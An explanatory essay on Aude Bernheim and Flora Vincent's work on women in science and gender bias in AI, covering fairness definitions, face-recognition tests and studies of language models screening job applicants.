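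Her argument rests on more than Lyon. In *Filles et sciences, « l'effet Scully » ?*, a study of 45 girls who like maths, Perronnet warns that too much emphasis on role models can backfire. A celebrated woman may look like an exception, or hide the obstacles that other women face. Perronnet points instead to class, race and the organisation of schools. After a 2018 reform let pupils choose their specialities, the share of girls taking no maths in their penultimate year rose from 17 per cent in 2019 to 45 per cent in 2021. Stereotypes cannot have changed much in two years, so the rules for choosing subjects must matter a great deal. Stereotypes could still help to explain why the gap between girls and boys widened once pupils had the choice.

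Vincent objects most strongly to talk of girls' lack of confidence. In Café pédagogique's *Plan filles / sciences* (2025), she responded to a new government plan on girls and maths, whose minister had again mentioned confidence. She argued that such talk makes matters worse by holding girls responsible, and cited research from the 1990s in which teachers gave boys 56 per cent of their time and girls 44 per cent. She found some measures interesting, including quotas in recruitment and action against sexist violence. The think tank Terra Nova (2025) read the plan differently, as the end of the idea that girls censor themselves.

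This criticism applies to part of what WAX Science did. The kit lists "self-censorship" as the first cause and advises readers to persuade a motivated person, "or yourself", to dare. But the list also includes teachers who expect less of girls and recruiters who offer women lower salaries for an identical CV, and 1000 Ambassadors was for adults. Vincent and Bernheim were right that meeting a woman scientist can change what some girls choose, but the evidence that awareness of stereotypes does so is much weaker.

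Vincent wrote that a next step for WAX Science was to "start evaluating our impact", but the association does not appear to have published any evaluation. At least one other person reused its work, making a text game based on the exhibition's biographies that appears on Echosciences Auvergne, a regional science network. It is unclear whether the association is still active. FCCIHK's *Dr Flora Vincent*, a biography from her years at the Weizmann Institute, describes its work in the present tense, but no later project is on public record.

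### From the laboratory to the algorithm

WAX Science mostly asked how many women there are in science and why there are not more. In a 2013 interview with Scientific American, Bernheim had already raised a different question, which was how the absence of women affects the things scientists make. She gave the example of ten drugs taken off the US market between 1997 and 2000, eight of which, she said, had effects specific to women that earlier studies had not investigated. On this view, the imbalance harms patients as well as the women who never became scientists.

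The book applies this question to AI. Both authors sat on the orientation committee of the Laboratoire de l'Égalité, a French organisation for gender equality. Belin published the book in the organisation's "Égale à Égal" series, which Annie Battle directs.

In the slides for *Artificial intelligence, not without her!*, a talk at the Council of Europe, Bernheim and Vincent begin by counting women in the field, much as the iGEM study did. Women hold 12 per cent of jobs in the digital sector, excluding marketing and communication, and had won three of 65 Turing prizes, the highest award in computer science. Bernheim and Vincent then turn from the field to the technology, asking, "AI is a sexist field but does it mean AI IS sexist ?" The rest of the talk covers AI systems, including how they pick up bias and whether they could help to reduce inequality.

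Bernheim follows the same order in *Artificial intelligence, not without her!*, a recorded lecture for the Paris university PSL. She spends the first two minutes on how one ends up writing a book, the next fifteen on the shortage of women in AI, which she calls "a statement of failure", and about thirty on what AI does with bias and what people can do about it.

Vincent and her co-author also kept WAX Science's habit of working with designers. Adrien Bernheim, who had helped illustrate the *Découvreuses* kit, made videos and an exhibition about the "sexist contagion" of algorithms. Marine Spaak drew a comic, *Demain, plus de sexisme ?* ("Tomorrow, no more sexism?"). Anyone may share these materials for free if they credit their creators.

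## What the book argues about gender bias in AI, and how it holds up

In March 2019, the month the book came out, Bernheim and Vincent set out its argument in an article for Hommes & Libertés, a French human rights magazine. They start from the shortage of women in AI. An engineer who writes face-recognition software tends to try it on himself and his colleagues, adjust it until it recognises them, and decide that it works. If they are all white men of about thirty, nobody may notice that it fails on other people. In 2016, for example, an official website rejected a photograph of Richard Lee, an engineer born in Taiwan, because its software classified his eyes as closed. Bernheim and Vincent suggest that having a developer like Lee on the team might have led someone to propose a test on Asian faces. Programmers also reuse one another's code and data, which spreads mistakes that nobody has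 rechecked.

According to the article, women made up 10 per cent of students on university computing courses and 11 per cent of those in computing and communication at engineering schools. In their slides, Bernheim and Vincent instead give 11 per cent as the share of women engineers who choose computer science, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. They also say that 56 per cent of women in technical jobs leave the field, twice the rate for men.

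Women still hold few of the jobs in AI. A French parliamentary report by Darcos, Lavarde and colleagues (2024) cites a UNESCO network's estimate that women hold 20 per cent of technical jobs in machine-learning companies and make up 12 per cent of AI researchers worldwide. In France, 18 per cent of computer engineers are women. *Intelligences artificielles et transformations du travail* (Delias, Nada and colleagues, 2026) puts women's share of AI jobs in 2021 at 22 per cent and of academic posts at 16 per cent. None of these figures covers the same people as the 2019 figures, so comparing them would not show whether women's share has grown.

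### Three places where bias gets in

Bernheim and Vincent begin with training data, the examples a machine-learning system learns its rules from. If 90 per cent of the faces in a database are men's, the system will probably be worse at recognising women. Even complete data can record past discrimination, as an expert from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office points out in Frauenfragen's *Les algorithmes ont un impact direct sur nos vies* (2024). Adding photographs of women would improve the face database, but adding CVs from an employer that preferred men would only reinforce that preference. Some systems exaggerate the imbalance. Delias and colleagues cite an investigation of an image generator in which women made up 7 per cent of the doctors pictured, compared with 39 per cent of doctors in the United States.

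Bias can also enter when a programmer turns a goal into a formula. Bernheim and Vincent's example is a program that has to pick the best pupil in a class. Suppose three pupils have these marks out of 20:

| Pupil | Autumn test | Spring test | Final exam | Yearly average | Progress, autumn to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 | 16 | 13 | 15 | −3 |
| Bruno | 11 | 12 | 16 | 13 | +5 |
| Chloé | 5 | 11 | 14 | 10 | +9 |

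Bruno has the best final exam, Anna the best average and Chloé the most progress. If the programmer adds up the last three columns, Bruno beats Chloé 34 to 33. If progress counts double, Chloé wins 42 to 39. None of these formulas uses sex as an input. But if the girls in a school did better during the year and the boys did better in final exams, the choice of formula would affect how many girls won. Bernheim and Vincent call such choices political and social, and worry that most of the people making them have no training in spotting stereotypes, including their own.

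Bernheim and Vincent say that no algorithm is perfectly fair, so developers have to set thresholds and make compromises, for instance between error rates and speed. They mention the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has explored 21 definitions of a fair algorithm, each partly mathematical and partly political.

### Why a system cannot be fair in every sense

A fairness definition is a mathematical condition that a system's decisions must meet to count as fair between groups. Several reasonable conditions can be impossible to meet at once. Suppose a program selects job candidates from two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A are qualified but only 20 in group B:

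| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 50 | 20 |
| People selected | 50 | 20 |
| Selected and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Selected but unqualified | 10 | 4 |
| Share of qualified people selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

A qualified person has the same chance in either group, and an employer can trust the selections equally. But an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to get through as one in group B. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is qualified, $t$ the share of qualified people selected, and $v$ the share of selected people who are qualified. The share of unqualified people selected is then

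$$f = t \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v}$$

If $t$ and $v$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, $f$ has to differ too, unless the program makes no wrong selections or selects no qualified people. To raise $f$ to 20 per cent in group B, the program would have to select 16 unqualified people, and only half of its selections from that group would be right.

The slides illustrate this problem with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation of software that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The software's maker replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, so Bernheim and Vincent are right that somebody has to choose a definition. The calculation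 also depends on the label "qualified" being accurate, although that label may come from biased records.

### Faces, job advertisements and Amazon

Bernheim and Vincent's best-known example is the work of Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT who found that face-analysis software struggled to detect her face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru published tests of three commercial systems on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The systems misjudged the sex of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but of no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. This supports the article's claim about whom the technology serves worst. However, a system's accuracy at guessing someone's sex can differ from its accuracy at recognising individuals.

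The article also says that Google's targeted advertisements offer women lower-paid jobs, which goes further than the best-known experiment on the subject. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta had simulated users visit job websites, varying only the sex listed in their Google settings. Advertisements from a career-coaching service that promised salaries above $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the men and 318 times for the women. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or competition from other advertisers had caused the difference.

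The Amazon example is accurate. The article says that a pilot programme penalised CVs containing the word "women" for technical posts. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and that it marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon realised in 2015 that the tool treated women unfairly. Its engineers neutralised the terms they had found but could not rule out that the tool would pick up others, and the company later disbanded the team. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Some retellings overstate what the tool did. Delias and colleagues, for example, write that it systematically rejected women's CVs, but Reuters reported that it penalised them.

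### Face recognition since 2025

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test, commissioned by the British government, of software that police use to search photographs of people they have detained. The software gives each photograph a similarity score, and the user can set a threshold below which it returns no match. The testers ran 3,914 searches for people who did not appear in the roughly 180,000 photographs, so any match was false.

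At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 3.8 per cent of searches for women and 1.5 per cent of searches for men. For Black women the rate was 9.9 per cent, and for Black men 0.4 per cent. Breaking the results down by sex or ethnicity alone would have hidden how high the rate was for Black women. Buolamwini had already argued for looking at the two together.

At a threshold of 0.9 the software made no false matches, which removed any inequality in them. But it found only 91.9 per cent of the people who were in the database, compared with 99.9 per cent without a threshold. The rate also differed by race, at 98 per cent for Asian people, 91 per cent for white people and 87 per cent for Black people.

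Not all newer systems behave this way. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* found no statistically significant differences between groups at the two higher of the three thresholds tested. But Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that gaps persist in the US standards institute's latest results, even though the most accurate systems have changed.

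### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now ask a general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to screen applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models pairs of CVs with the same education and experience but a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. They asked the models whether each candidate should get a phone interview for a real entry-level job. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended only the man in 1,750 of 48,048 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

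The order of "Mr." and "Ms." in a question can affect a model's choice more than the candidates' sex does. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) asked several models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Ministral chose the woman 1.39 per cent of the time with the titles in one order and 99.86 per cent of the time with them reversed. The average is about 51 per cent, so Ministral was mostly responding to the order, and testing only the first order would have suggested extreme sexism. Gemma favoured women in both orders, at 87 and 99 per cent, while Llama-3.1 leaned slightly towards men, choosing the woman 41 per cent of the time in each.

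*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 real CVs. Women were 14 per cent more likely to be hired than men with the same CV, but most models recommended paying them less. The overall pay difference was under three cents on the dollar. Telling the models to uphold diversity and fairness did not reliably reduce these biases.

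Gender bias can also interact with age. Walsh, writing for the University of California, describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 CVs. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, with less experience, and rated older men as more qualified. The wording of a job advertisement may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites earlier work in which ChatGPT repeated the masculine framing of advertisements in male-dominated fields when judging candidates.

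Bernheim and Vincent were right to expect gender bias in automated hiring, but its direction is less predictable than their examples suggest. If models only copied society's habits from their training data, most should favour men. Gao and colleagues think that later training, in which developers correct a model's behaviour, pushed the newer models past neutral to favouring women. They did not test this, and GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023. If they are right, much of the bias now comes from what developers reward, which fits Bernheim and Vincent's point about turning goals into formulas.

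### AI as a tool for equality

Bernheim and Vincent also think AI can help women, and they discussed this again in *We must educate algorithms* (The UNESCO Courier, 2020). One of their examples is a Google tool that measures how long women appear on screen in films. Software can do this for hundreds of films, far more than a person could time by hand. Such a tool has to judge the sex of each face, which is the task Buolamwini and Gebru tested. If its error rates were like those they found, it would miscount darker-skinned women in particular.

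Another example involves Jess Wade, a British physicist who writes Wikipedia biographies of women scientists. Only 17 per cent of Wikipedia's pages about people are about women, according to the University of Bern's *Can artificial intelligence be unbiased?* Software can search news and scientific papers for people who deserve an article but do not have one, and volunteers can then check and write the entries. Adding these articles would also improve the data from which later systems learn.

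The slides propose using AI to ensure equal pay, diagnose inequality in workplaces and rewrite texts in gender-neutral language. They also propose that software recommend as many women as men for each job. This last proposal adopts its own definition of fairness, and it has drawbacks. If the program in the hiring example above had to split its 70 selections equally between the two groups, at least 15 of the 35 people selected from group B would be unqualified, and at least 15 qualified people in group A would miss out. The proposal is much easier to defend for jobs where women and men are equally qualified, or where the records understate women's ability, because these drawbacks then shrink or disappear.

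### Would a more mixed team build fairer systems?

The book argues that new points of view emerge once a team is diverse enough, according to *L'intelligence artificielle, avec elles !*, a summary by the French careers service Onisep. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested a related idea in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) with about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29 per cent of them women. Each engineer had to write a program that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of information found in a job application. The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative data and others data with realistic gaps. Some of those with the flawed data also received a reminder about bias, and others received the reminder and a short technical guide. To test for discrimination, the researchers changed only a person's sex and checked whether the prediction changed.

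Most of the bias came from the data. The researchers found no evidence that women or ethnic minority engineers wrote less biased programs. Reminders made the predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias, which is discouraging for anyone who, like WAX Science, hopes to reduce bias by raising awareness. The technical guide reduced bias among engineers who understood and followed it, but most did not follow it.

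Mixed teams still had an advantage in accuracy. Two men tended to make similar errors, while the errors of a man and a woman were less alike, so averaging their predictions cancelled more of them out. If two programs have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+r)}{2}$$

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are unrelated ($r = 0$) but does not reduce it when they are identical ($r = 1$). This is a real argument for mixed teams, but it concerns the size of the errors, and a more accurate system can still treat women worse than men.

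The experiment does not settle the question, because it did not test the situation in Bernheim and Vincent's example, where a colleague looks at the test photographs and asks where the dark-skinned women are. Such a question might well help, but the engineers in the experiment worked alone, about 80 per cent of them on a graded homework assignment, and none could collect new data. The results do suggest that hiring women will not fix a system if everyone has to use the same bad data.

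They also support another part of the article, on gendered innovations. This approach, associated with the Stanford historian Londa Schiebinger, builds sex and gender into the design of research and technology. Its advocates test drugs on both male and female mice, plan bus routes using separate data on women's and men's journeys, and want crash-test dummies with builds other than that of a 70-kilogram man. Bernheim and Vincent write that the shortage of women in science is fundamental, but that scientists must go beyond it because few of them know how to take sex and gender into account. A team of men can learn this skill, which a team of women may not have.

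### The algorithm or the institution?

Isabelle Collet, a computer scientist and professor at the University of Geneva, objects to the way people tell the Amazon story. In Marcos (2021), *Pour la Journée des droits des femmes, le sexisme des algorithmes*, she says that Amazon blamed a sexist AI when the sexism lay in its own hiring policy, and that the AI served as a scapegoat ("bouc émissaire"). Bernheim and Vincent do not really disagree, since they write that society's stereotypes contaminate AI. But their phrases "sexist contagion" and "macho" algorithms make it easier to forget the employer's role.

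Collet is right that the pattern the tool learned already existed. It is harder to show that Amazon's recruiters were to blame, because most of the CVs came from men. A fair employer with few female applicants could also end up with records from which software learns to prefer men. The algorithm did make the problem easier to find because, as Cowgill and colleagues point out, researchers can examine a program in ways that they can rarely examine a recruiter.

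The British police software supports Collet's view better. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces knew the system was biased against women and ethnic minorities, but successfully lobbied to keep using it because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office replies in its *Summary* (2025) that trained staff check every match, and that the government has bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The police will still have to choose those settings. Courts may also hold suppliers responsible. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

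Some feminists think the deeper problem is who owns AI and what it is for. During the Paris AI summit in 2025, Les Nouvelles News argued that AI as currently designed and funded can only amplify sexism. The hiring tests are evidence against so absolute a claim, since some models show no gap and many favour women. Delias and colleagues make a broader case, which these tests don't address. They object to the metals, water and electricity that AI consumes, often at the expense of poorer countries, and to the badly paid work of labelling data, much of it done by women in precarious situations. They also argue that women leave technology mainly because of discrimination and sexual violence, which role models do nothing to stop.

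Bernheim and Vincent emphasise better data and fairer tests, which would help the people a system makes decisions about but would not raise the pay of the people who label its data. Delias and colleagues describe attempts to build feminist AI, mostly workshops, artworks and prototypes. They also describe researchers who want to refuse the technology altogether, whereas Bernheim and Vincent would rather change it from within.
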